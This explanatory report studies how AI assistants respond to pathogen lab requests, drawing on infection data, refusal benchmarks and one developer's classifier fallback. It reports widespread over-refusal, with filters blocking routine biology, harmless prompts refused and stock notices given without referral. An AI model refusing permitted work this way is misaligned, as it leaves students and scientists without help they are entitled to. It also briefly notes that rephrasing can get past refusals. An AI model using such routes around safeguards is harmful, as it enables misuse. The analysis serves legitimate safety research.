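# How AI assistants should respond to requests for help with pathogen laboratory work: refusal, safe completion, containment questions and verified access

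## Laboratory accidents, containment and the four possible responses

Microbiology laboratories grow, store and test microorganisms, some of which make people ill. Hospitals do this work to diagnose patients, universities to teach and study disease, and companies to make vaccines. The people doing it range from technologists with decades of experience to students in their first week, and some now ask AI assistants practical questions. An assistant cannot see the room, the equipment or how well the person asking has been trained. Its developer has to decide in advance how it will respond to questions about pathogen work, and that decision affects both the risk of accidental infection and the risk that someone will use the help to cause harm deliberately.

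### How people catch infections in laboratories

A laboratory-acquired infection is one caught through laboratory work, either by the worker or by someone the worker then exposes. A needle or a piece of broken glass can carry the organism through the skin, and a splash or an unwashed hand can bring it to the eyes, nose or mouth. People used to swallow it when they sucked liquid into a pipette by mouth, and they still swallow it from dirty hands, food or a chewed pen. They can also breathe it in.

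Inhalation is the hardest route of exposure to notice, because the droplets are too fine to see and ordinary steps such as pipetting, mixing and centrifuging samples can produce them. *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* (Ravnholdt, Ratnesar-Shumate and Santarpia, 2025) describes an experiment in which novices and experienced scientists did the same routine work. The novices put an average of 14.7 colony-forming units (live microbes able to grow into a colony) into each cubic metre of air, against 9.9 for the experienced group. In a second experiment, flipping open a snap-top tube produced 8,000. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the concentration of the culture also matters, but bad technique can clearly have a much larger effect than the ordinary difference between a beginner and an expert. Investigators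 seldom find the exact moment of exposure. Of the 125 aerosol infections the review collected, 101 had no identified source more specific than general laboratory procedures, and some of the people who fell ill had never handled the organism.

Canada has unusually good data on which exposures end in illness, because its licensed laboratories must report exposures whether or not anyone gets sick. In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,058 people exposed from 2016 to 2024, of whom 36 developed a suspected or confirmed infection. Inhalation accounted for 663 exposures but only 6 infections, while ingestion accounted for 12 exposures and 7 infections. Part of that gap probably arises because everyone in the room is reported as exposed when someone drops a flask, but nobody notices a contaminated pen until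 its owner has diarrhoea. For 11 of the 36 infected people, nobody could identify the route of exposure.

### Containment and the people who oversee it

Containment is the practices, equipment and building features that keep a pathogen away from people and the environment. Laboratories commonly grade it in four biosafety levels (BSL). BSL-1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and it requires little beyond a bench, a sink and good habits. BSL-2 is for organisms that cause moderately severe human disease, such as *Salmonella*. It adds specific training, restricted entry and, for steps likely to create aerosols, a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker. BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease through the air. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* describes BSL-3 laboratories as separate from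 other work areas, with double-door entry, filtered air and lower pressure inside than out, so that a leak draws air inwards. BSL-4 is for the most dangerous agents, which often have no treatment. Its workers wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

Biosafety specialists also sort pathogens into risk groups, from 1 to 4, by how much harm each can do. For a long time, many laboratories chose the biosafety level by matching it to the risk group. The World Health Organization (WHO) stopped equating the two in the fourth edition (2020) of its *Laboratory biosafety manual*, first published in 1983. The manual defines risk as the probability that a hazard will cause harm combined with the severity of that harm, and laboratories now have to assess both for the specific work they plan to do. They gather information, evaluate the risks, then choose, implement and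 later review controls. All laboratories must meet some core requirements, and they add heightened measures where the assessment calls for them. In WHO's example, COVID-19, rapid tests were done outside laboratories, while growing the same virus live needed much stricter containment.

An AI assistant policy that bases responses on an organism's name repeats the practice, which WHO gave up, of matching each organism to a fixed containment level. Two people asking about the same strain can face very different risks, depending on how much of it they handle, what they do to it and who supervises them. The newer approach is harder for beginners, who can easily follow a fixed level but may not be competent to make a risk assessment.

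In most institutions that person is, or answers to, the biosafety officer, who advises on and checks the safe handling of biological agents, trains staff, inspects rooms, helps write risk assessments and investigates accidents. An institutional biosafety committee, usually a mix of scientists, safety staff and outside members, reviews proposed work before it starts and decides what containment it needs. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health requires such committees at institutions that take its money for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA. That rule does not cover a class exercise with an unmodified strain. Many universities send all pathogen work through the committee anyway, but at others a student project can begin before anyone outside the course has looked at it.

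Teaching laboratories vary widely. *A biosafety level 2 virology lab for biotechnology undergraduates* describes classes at a college in Jerusalem, where roughly 20 to 50 students work in pairs, under personal supervision, in safety cabinets. *Risk Management Assessments and Recommendations Among Students, Staffs, and Health Care Workers* found that a teaching microbiology laboratory met 32 of the 61 items on a BSL-2 checklist. A student in either laboratory could truthfully tell an assistant that they work in a "BSL-2 lab".

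### What the infection counts can support

Nobody knows how many laboratory-acquired infections happen in a year. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) is the widest recent count and covers 250 reports from 2000 to 2024, describing 712 human infections. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories for 227 infections and five deaths. Needlestick injuries and poor use of protective equipment or containment were major risk factors in both settings. The review describes most causes as unknown or under-reported.

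An overlapping team counted 309 infections with 51 pathogens in an earlier review, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023). Eight of the infections were fatal. Risk group 2 organisms, the kind handled in BSL-2 laboratories, caused 81 per cent of them, and *Salmonella* Typhimurium alone caused 154, or about half. The team attributed 69 per cent of all infections to procedural error, a broad category that includes inadequate training, wrong equipment and poor handwashing.

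Those proportions depend heavily on one US outbreak. The review counted all 109 people infected in it, including workers' and students' family members. Without that outbreak, *Salmonella* Typhimurium falls from half of the infections to 45 out of 200, and procedural error from 69 per cent to a little over half. North America also supplied 79 per cent of the cases, which probably reflects where people publish. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their data may be only "the tip of the iceberg", and few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. As an indication of what such data may miss, *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* cites a 2002–2004 survey in which about a third of clinical laboratories reported at least one infection.

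Canadian figures suggest that inexperience contributes to laboratory accidents. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 exposure incidents involving 132 people. The 13 students among them had a median of zero years of laboratory experience. Facilities cited human factors, such as slips and cut corners, in 62 per cent of the incidents and training failures in 32 per cent. From 2016 to 2024, students made up 8 of the 36 infected people but only about a tenth of those who were exposed and stayed well, although a difference of that size between job roles could be due to chance.

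In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) looked at nine incidents that ended in infection and found that most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. *Salmonella* and *E. coli* caused six of the nine. Experienced staff also do most of the work, and the Canadian system does not collect workforce size or hours, so nobody can calculate a risk per person from these numbers.

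The kind of harm also differs by setting. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, modelled 1,126 incidents and found that deaths depended mainly on how dangerous the pathogen was, whereas outbreaks of five or more cases depended more on how and where people worked. Students were among the groups that appeared more often in outbreaks than in deaths. The United States has had several outbreaks that fit this finding, in which a fairly mild organism spread from a loosely run teaching laboratory.

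### The *Salmonella* outbreaks

*Salmonella* Typhimurium causes diarrhoea, fever and cramps, usually for four to seven days, and can kill infants, old people and those with weak immune systems. It is also a standard teaching organism that suppliers sell. In October 2010 PulseNet, the US network that compares DNA fingerprints of bacteria from patients, detected a cluster of infections with a single strain. That December health officials in New Mexico identified three people infected with the strain: a student, and two children of students taking microbiology courses on two community college campuses.

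By the end of June 2011, the outbreak had reached 109 cases in 38 states, including one death, according to the final report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *2011 Salmonella Outbreak Associated with Lab Exposure* (2012). Investigators interviewed 32 of the ill people and compared them with 64 people of similar age with other illnesses. Sixty per cent of the ill people interviewed had been exposed to a microbiology laboratory in the week before falling ill, against 2 per cent of the comparison group. The outbreak strain also matched a commercial strain present in several of the laboratories. This is strong evidence that laboratories were a source, but not that they were the source of all 109 cases, since 40 per cent of the ill people interviewed reported no such exposure and up to four cases a week of this strain are normal.

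CDC and its partners then surveyed staff at laboratories with and without associated illness. Both groups had similar safety policies, so written rules evidently did not account for the difference in illness. Staff at the laboratories with illness were less likely to know of biosafety training materials, and the laboratories without illness were more likely to teach people the symptoms of *Salmonella* infection. A survey like this cannot prove that knowledge made the difference.

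CDC's *Human Salmonella Typhimurium Infections* (2014) describes a second such outbreak, with 41 cases between November 2013 and May 2014 and 10 of 28 patients admitted to hospital. Of 21 people interviewed, 18 were taking a biology or microbiology course. Many had worked without gloves or coats, had not washed their hands, or had used the same pens and notebooks inside and outside the laboratory. Many could not recall any safety training. CDC's *Lab Advisory* (2017) records a third outbreak in 2017, with 24 cases in 16 states and six people in hospital. The patients ranged from under one year old to 57, according to a University of North Carolina campus notice (UNC, 2017), so not all of them were students. CDC's *Advice to Students and Employees in Microbiology Laboratories* warns that people can carry bacteria home on coats, pens, notebooks and phones.

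Together the three outbreaks involved 174 people, 20 more than Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide for this organism over two decades, so even cases that a national health agency has published can be missing from the count.

Matluk, Grieser and colleagues (2013), in *Salmonella Typhimurium Infections Associated with a Community College Microbiology Laboratory*, traced two infections in Maine to one college class. They sent a survey to 106 students and got 14 answers, too few to generalise from; four of the 14 said they always wore gloves. Investigators also found equipment in disrepair, badly stored coats and mobile phones in the laboratory. They did not establish whether handling the culture, a spill or dirty equipment had caused the infections, but they concluded that a class at that level should not have been using *Salmonella*. The American Society for Microbiology's guidelines require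 students to be competent at BSL-1 work before they start on BSL-2.

### Accident and misuse

None of these students meant harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of biological knowledge to cause harm, and a request can carry a high risk of an accident and a low risk of misuse, or the reverse.

| | Lower misuse risk | Higher misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher accident risk** | A new student with no trained person nearby asks how to culture *Salmonella* | An untrained user asks for help growing a pathogen that could spread widely, in a place they will not describe |
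| **Lower accident risk** | A hospital technologist asks what protective equipment a BSL-2 room requires | Someone who handles no microbes asks how to make a virus spread more easily |

Lower-risk organisms can still be used to harm people. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately infected 751 people with *Salmonella* Typhimurium through restaurant salad bars. But the organism cannot start a pandemic, and most people who ask how to grow it need to know for coursework or a job.

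Misuse and accidents call for different policies because the people behind them behave differently. A policy against misuse has to stop a few users who will lie about who they are and rephrase a question until they get an answer, and a single failure could be very harmful. Preventing accidents means changing how a large number of honest but undertrained people work in the lab. Most of them will answer truthfully if the assistant asks a question. They also already have the culture, or soon will, so withholding an answer does not remove the hazard. A developer could therefore do well at keeping dangerous knowledge from attackers without changing the number of students who carry *Salmonella* home.

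### Four responses and one student

An assistant can respond to a request for bench help in four main ways, and can combine them:

- Refusal gives the user none of the substance requested, whether the model declines or a safety filter, a separate program that screens the exchange, blocks it.
- Safe completion is an answer as helpful as a safety policy on its content allows, whatever the user's presumed intent; developers can train models to answer this way, and can have them build in the hazards, the containment needed and a referral to a supervisor.
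- A containment check is a question about facility, training or oversight that the assistant asks before or while it helps.
- Verified access reserves fuller help for users or organisations whose identity, affiliation and purpose somebody has checked, typically through an access programme that the developer runs.

Suppose a new student on an introductory course has a *Salmonella* strain for a project and a supervisor who is rarely in the room. The student asks an assistant for help culturing the strain, mentioning the organism and the course but not the state of the room, whether anyone has taught the student to work at BSL-1, or whether there is a small child at home. The student may not know that these details matter. The student may also not know that CDC advises teaching laboratories to use non-pathogenic or weakened strains where possible. If so, the most useful advice is to ask the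 instructor whether the project needs this organism.

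## Deciding what to refuse, and what refusal costs

A student's message to an AI assistant passes through several automated systems before a reply appears, and any of them can end the exchange. The student rarely knows which one did. This matters because the filters around the main model, unlike the model itself, generally cannot explain a refusal.

### Where refusals come from

Developers train models to refuse by showing them example requests paired with the desired replies, some of which are refusals, and rewarding them for declining similar requests. The trained model processes the whole request before replying, so it can decline one part, give a reason and suggest someone to ask. It can also wrongly decline a harmless question that closely resembles the dangerous ones it was trained to refuse.

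Many developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that judge whether a piece of text belongs to a restricted category. One classifier can check the request before the main model starts, and another can check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway. The developer sets how suspicious a text must look before the classifier blocks it. Lowering this threshold stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. When a classifier blocks a request or answer, the user usually sees only a stock notice. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) identified such blocks in its test records by set phrases, such as "Content violates usage guidelines" from the developer xAI.

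Some developers use fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of blocking it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with fallback in June 2026 and called it "a far better experience than an outright refusal". In its effect on accidents, fallback is much closer to answering than to refusing, because the student still gets help with the culture and any safety advice the second model includes, unless that model also declines.

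### Requests to refuse whoever asks

Some requests deserve a refusal even when the person asking is honest and has a real laboratory problem. Suppose answering a class of requests raises the probability of a catastrophe by *p*, the catastrophe would kill *H* people, and answering would prevent *B* deaths. Refusing then saves more lives in expectation whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *B*.

Suppose that *H* is one million and *p* is one in 100,000. Answering then causes ten deaths on average. The review by Dhawan and colleagues of infections from 2000 to 2024 found 13 deaths in research and clinical laboratories together. Even if the true number is several times higher, better answers to one narrow class of questions could have prevented only a small share of those deaths. These numbers for *p* and *H* are invented, but they show why accident prevention alone cannot justify answering when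 the worst outcome is a pandemic. The benefit to medical research is a stronger reason to answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

Estimates of *p* vary widely. Because *p* measures only what the assistant's answer adds, it is close to zero for anything in an ordinary textbook. A randomised trial cited in the BioTIER study, described below, found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall improvement at virology-related laboratory work, although so many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect. Anthropic concluded from its own assessments a year later that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The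 trial is weak evidence about models that much stronger. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the company's September 2026 account of five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons.

Without limits, the argument would justify refusing almost any biology question, since nobody can prove that *p* is exactly zero. It is convincing only for topics where a catastrophe is a realistic outcome and the answer supplies something hard to get, which excludes culturing a teaching strain of *Salmonella*. The developer still has to decide where the boundary lies, and experts have only recently begun to describe it in enough detail to test.

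### Who should get an answer

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far. It comes from researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions put to every model in the same way. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets. The second set's name includes the term dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is standard for legitimate research whose results or methods could readily be misused.

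| Set | Prompts | What it contains | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics with the greatest potential for misuse, such as getting round the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, except vetted researchers testing the safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
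| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless or general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues sorted the prompts by potential for misuse, and this sometimes conflicts with preventing accidents. Their Biomedical DURC set includes seven prompts about biosafety paperwork, such as example risk assessments for BSL-2 and BSL-3 work, because a convincing document could help someone obtain controlled materials. But a beginner whose laboratory has to assess its own risks has good reason to ask for an example. Under this scheme, an assistant would refuse the request unless someone had verified the beginner. It would still explain the general ideas behind risk assessment, which the Related Biology set covers along with containment levels and protective equipment.

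Our student's request to grow a purchased strain of a common risk group 2 bacterium for coursework has no obvious place in the scheme. The Related Biology set covers the growth and metabolism of harmless microbes and the general biology of pathogens. The Biomedical DURC set covers isolating pathogens from environmental samples and several laboratory techniques for viruses. The request falls somewhere between the two, and many of the people most likely to have an accident ask questions like this.

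### How BioTIER scores a reply

Marshall and colleagues put each prompt to each model ten times, with no follow-up questions. If the provider's system reported a block, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three AI graders voted on whether the reply contained the specific information the user had asked for. A reply that included warnings or gave only part of that information still counted as an answer. A reply that gave only general or related information counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96 per cent of the replies they judged.

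That rule suits a measure of access to dangerous information, but it leaves out most of what matters for accidents. Culture instructions get the same mark whether or not they include the hazards, the containment needed and a referral to a supervisor, and a refusal gets the same mark whether it is a single line or explains how people catch the organism. A developer who tuned a model to this score would have no incentive to improve the safety content of either kind of reply. The benchmark also does not grade accuracy, so a wrong answer to a dangerous question counts against a model as much as a correct one.

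Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 398 prompts that they think an assistant should not answer for a general user. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 per cent. With rates this varied, one developer's refusal may do little if another assistant will answer, a problem the researchers address in their cross-model analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless Related Biology prompts, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5 per cent of the 398 prompts and answered 78.7 per cent of the Related Biology prompts.

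Over-refusal by the two strictest models was concentrated in what Marshall and colleagues call "close-to-boundary" themes, such as virology, diagnostics and biosafety, which account for 60 of the 144 harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 refused the equivalent of about 34 harmless prompts, so if all of its errors fell among those 60, it refused more than half of them. Marshall and colleagues take the concentration as a sign that the safeguards need finer boundaries and do not block biology in general. That is less reassuring for people who work with pathogens, because many of their ordinary questions are close to the boundary.

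Stricter refusal does not have to increase over-refusal. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested only weeks earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. Nearly all its refusals now came from the provider's filter; none had before. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that a gain in safety need not bring an equal rise in over-refusal.

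In the same repeat test, two other models had become more permissive, by 15 and 12 percentage points, and only Claude Opus 4.8 had not changed. Developers can change the safeguards around a model without changing its name. A university that chose an assistant on its May score could have been using a noticeably different product by July, so anyone who relies on such scores needs to repeat the test regularly.

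### Why routine work sets off the filters

BioTIER uses short, direct questions. Wintermute and colleagues tested longer tasks, in which an AI agent has to open files, run analyses and return a result. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 red-team tasks, which are fictional projects that conceal a biological hazard. The team tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it use tools, and ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the red-team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks.

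One pair of tasks shows how this can happen. The routine task is a request for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin. The word "toxin" is alarming, but the request is legitimate, since a team developing an antivenom might want such proteins. The red-team task is a dangerous request, worded neutrally, for help producing a protein that analysis shows to be a toxin.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that surface wording drives most refusals. They cite a strong correlation (*r* = 0.91) between how often each configuration refused routine tasks and how often it refused red-team tasks. This is weaker support than it looks, because a cautious system would refuse more of both whatever the reason for its caution. Better evidence is that most refusals came from provider filters, which acted before the agent had worked through the biology. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine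 tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent.

The gap between refusals of routine and red-team tasks also widened from BSL-1 to BSL-3. This is a problem for people who do legitimate work in high-containment laboratories, because the assistant becomes less likely to help with ordinary analysis as the organism becomes more dangerous to handle. The study used computer tasks and did not test whether requests for bench help follow the same pattern.

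Having a model assess the biology may help it refuse dangerous tasks a little more often. In a separate test, Wintermute and colleagues asked the agents to judge whether each task raised a biosecurity concern, without carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok models correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the red-team tasks, compared with 13 per cent when they were just given the task. But GPT-5.5 also refused 20 per cent of the routine tasks in one configuration. Asking a model to look for danger seems to make it flag more tasks of both kinds. Filters blocked so many runs that the comparison rests on a small sample.

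Some evidence suggests that refusals depend on more than alarming words. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 groups of three protein-design requests. The requests in each group differ only in the target protein: a human protein in the benign version, one from a serious pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism in the dual-use version. On the benign requests, Anthropic's models refused 10 per cent of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 per cent of requests to design an enzyme. No dangerous organism appears in either, so the kind of work evidently affected refusals too. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that words describing the task could still explain the difference.

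### What a refusal rate leaves out

Refusal rate is a poor way to rank models because a model can score highly by refusing everything. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 and found overall refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. They then measured how well each model separated dual-use from benign requests using Youden's *J*, a standard statistic that here equals the share of dual-use requests refused minus the share of benign requests refused. A model that refused every dual-use request and no benign ones would score 1, and one that refused both equally often would score 0.

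Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, but it refused 95.3 per cent of dual-use requests and 91.5 per cent of benign ones, so its *J*, the difference between the two rates, was only 0.04. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by *J*, at 0.79, because it refused 81.7 per cent of dual-use requests and only 3 per cent of benign ones. Claude Opus became stricter but less discriminating in version 4.7. Versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all refused every dual-use request, but refusals of benign requests rose from about a third in the first two versions to 76.6 per cent in 4.7, and *J* fell from about 0.67 to 0.23.

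*J* counts refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though some of the dual-use requests in RefusalBench are plausible research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. When Weidener and colleagues replaced them with 15 requests that nobody should answer, the ranking changed considerably, and one model's *J* rose from 0.13 to 0.92. A developer therefore has to decide which requests deserve refusal before using any such score to judge whether a model is refusing well.

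Counting refusals also overlooks replies that hedge but still help. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and gave partial, hedged answers to at least a tenth of them. Only about a third of those 540 partial answers cited safety, biosecurity or dual-use concerns. The rest hedged for other reasons, so a cautious tone is not good evidence that an answer contains useful safety advice.

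### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 shows the drawbacks of a very broad block and how quickly a developer can narrow it. When the model went on general release in June 2026, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It doubted that this was still enough because it was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

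It illustrated the second reason with a test on the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Models in Fable 5's class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, without any specific training for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic reported that all of Fable 5's safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The figure could be that low even if nearly every biology question was blocked, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. The company later confirmed that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and said that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, biologists lost little, since they still had the older model's help, but they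 did have to put up with interruptions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported complaints about harmless requests triggering the safeguards and sessions stopping mid-task.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate restricted from permitted content, and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, then retrained the classifier with new data produced from the revised rules. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. The update mainly helped people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results, clinical work and biology lessons.

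The 85 per cent reduction covers all biology fallbacks, so it can't be used to work out how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research requests. The company also kept what it calls a safety margin, which means it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

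The restriction remains on the newer versions. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5.2, 5.1 and 5, says that a large fraction of dual-use biology requests still fall back to another model, now Claude Opus 5. Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's most capable model for life sciences research, is open only to organisations it has vetted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

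According to the help page, the classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's latest message, so a course handout about a pathogen could trigger a block that the student's own words would not. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice of the switch to another model and a label showing which model answered. In software that a university or company builds on Anthropic's developer interface, fallback is off until the builder sets it up, and a blocked request stops. The customer also pays for biology requests that the classifier blocks before any answer appears, a rule Anthropic says it adopted to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

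Anthropic's published categories don't make clear whether the student's request would be blocked. Culturing a bacterium for a class is education, which the August update was meant to unblock, but it is also practical work with a pathogen. If the classifier flags the request, the student will probably get an answer from Opus 5 instead. With a developer that blocks requests without falling back to another model, the student would get only the notice.

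### What the student learns from a refusal

A student who gets a stock notice about usage guidelines learns that the request may have broken a rule, but not that the culture could infect them or someone at home, or that a harmless strain is an option. Because the culture came from a college, the student may reasonably conclude that the filter made a mistake.

Users learn less about a hazard from a refusal when the assistant also refuses many harmless requests. By a rough calculation from the RefusalBench results, Kimi K2.6 was only 1.04 times as likely to refuse a dual-use request as a benign one, so its refusals carried almost no information about risk. Grok 4.20 was 27 times as likely. The ratios for bench questions may be quite different, but users who have seen an assistant block many ordinary biology questions still have little reason to take the next block as a warning. The Next Web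 reported that Fable 5's over-blocking had become "a running joke" by August.

Even a well-targeted refusal is more useful if it includes what the student can do next. The assistant might write: "I can't give instructions for culturing *Salmonella*. It can make you ill, and people have carried it home from teaching laboratories to their families. Before you handle it, I'd suggest asking your instructor whether a harmless strain would work and who will supervise you. Your institution's biosafety officer can tell you what room and training you need."

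This reply withholds everything the student asked for, and BioTIER's graders would record it as a refusal. It gives an attacker nothing of value. Even the strict BioTIER scheme classes general information about containment and protective equipment as something everyone should receive, so preventing misuse is no reason for a developer to leave that information out.

Current refusals seldom seem to refer users to a professional such as a biosafety officer. Weidener and colleagues sorted refusals by their main reason, and referral was one of the categories. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, 2,218 were labelled "safety policy" instead. Part of that total may come from the coding, because the team automatically gave that label to blocks by a provider's filter. But users whose requests were blocked this way would not have received a referral either.

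A developer can improve refusals without retraining the main model by attaching a fixed message to each category that its filter blocks. The message for pathogen work could mention the risk of infection, warn against taking contaminated belongings home and tell the user to speak to a supervisor before starting. It would be less precise than a model's reply to the specific request, and it could not suggest a substitute for a particular organism.

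CDC found that teaching people the symptoms was associated with less illness, which gives some reason, though not proof, to expect the extra sentences to help. The advice also depends on other people being available. If the instructor is away and the college has no biosafety officer, the student still has the culture and nobody to ask about it.

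## Estimating what refused users do next

Whether a refusal makes an accident less likely depends on what the student with the *Salmonella* culture does next. There are five main possibilities:

- The student can give up, which removes the risk from this piece of work altogether. A hobbyist who has not bought anything yet is more likely to do this than a student whose course requires the experiment.
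- The student can ask a supervisor, who can look at the room, watch the student work, suggest a harmless strain or call the project off. This usually lowers the risk.
- The student can rephrase the request. If the assistant then answers, the help may be much the same as before, but the new wording may omit details that would have prompted a warning.
- The student can search the web. CDC and WHO publish good safety guidance, but someone looking for a method may read only the method. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, although they measured performance on biosecurity-related tasks and not accidents.
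- The student can use another model. The risk then depends on how accurate that model is and whether it mentions the hazards.

Displacement, a refused user's move to another source, can make the work safer or more dangerous, depending on the source. Compared with getting an answer from the assistant, a student is probably better off asking a supervisor and worse off using a careless website.

### The accident formula

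Let *a* be the share of askers who go on to do the work, and *r* the risk of an accident each time someone does it. With R for refused and A for answered, refusal lowers the number of accidents only if:

a_R × r_R < a_A × r_A

Each side is the expected number of accidents per asker, assuming that everyone who goes ahead does the work once. The table applies the formula to 1,000 askers, using invented numbers.

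| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Share who do the work (*a*) | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| People who do the work | 600 | 450 |
| Accident risk per attempt (*r*) | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Expected accidents | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In this example, refusal stops 150 people, which prevents 0.3 accidents. The other 450 carry on at twice the risk, which adds 0.9 accidents. Refusal therefore leads to 50% more accidents overall, even though it looks like the more cautious policy.

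The two policies carry equal total risk when r_R/r_A equals a_A/a_R, which here is 0.6/0.45, or 1.33. If refusal cuts the number of people doing the work by a quarter, a one-third rise in the risk per attempt cancels the benefit.

A policy designer can use this comparison without the true accident rate, which nobody knows, because only the ratio of the two risks matters.

The formula treats all accidents as equally bad. If some are worse than others, *r* should be the expected harm per attempt, so that an infection likely to spread counts for more than one that affects only the worker. The formula also leaves out misuse, so it does not apply to requests that an assistant should refuse no matter who asks.

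### What could reverse the result

Refusal leads to fewer accidents if the other sources are nearly as safe as the assistant. If r_R is 0.0025 instead of 0.004, the refused group has 1.125 accidents, compared with 1.2 in the answered group.

Answers may also encourage people who would otherwise have stopped, because clear instructions can make difficult work look manageable. If this raised a_A to 0.9, answering would lead to 1.8 accidents, the same number as refusing, and any further rise would make refusal safer.

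The people an answer encourages are probably less prepared than average, so r_A would rise along with a_A. Smaller increases in each would then be enough to make answering lead to more accidents than refusing. With a_A at 0.75 and r_A at 0.0025, answering leads to 1.875 accidents. An answer could also raise r_A without encouraging anyone new, if users trust the assistant and stop checking with a supervisor. With a_A still at 0.6, the two policies would lead to the same number of accidents if r_A were 0.003.

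Studies of whether refusal makes users less safe should count accidents per person who asked, including those who gave up, and not just accidents per attempt. Cautious people may be the first to give up, which would raise the accident rate per attempt even if refusal made nobody less safe. If refusal changed only who dropped out, the total number of accidents could not rise. It would rise only if some of those who carried on had worse information or supervision than they would have had with an answer.

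### How many people carry on

Nobody appears to have published a survey or usage logs showing what scientists do after an assistant refuses them. Surveys of scientists mainly address other questions. BioInformatics' *2026 Perceptions of AI Survey Insights Beyond the Bench* (2026) covers how 443 researchers perceive, adopt and trust AI, and SciPinion's *AI in Scientific Practice* (2026) tracks how experts' opinions of AI change from year to year.

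The best evidence on refused users in general comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, who analysed public logs of conversations with 15 models. Model outputs are partly random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered users would have been badly misleading for some models. For one, the raw gap was 21 points but shrank to 3 once Kireyev adjusted for the content of the requests, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever reply they get.

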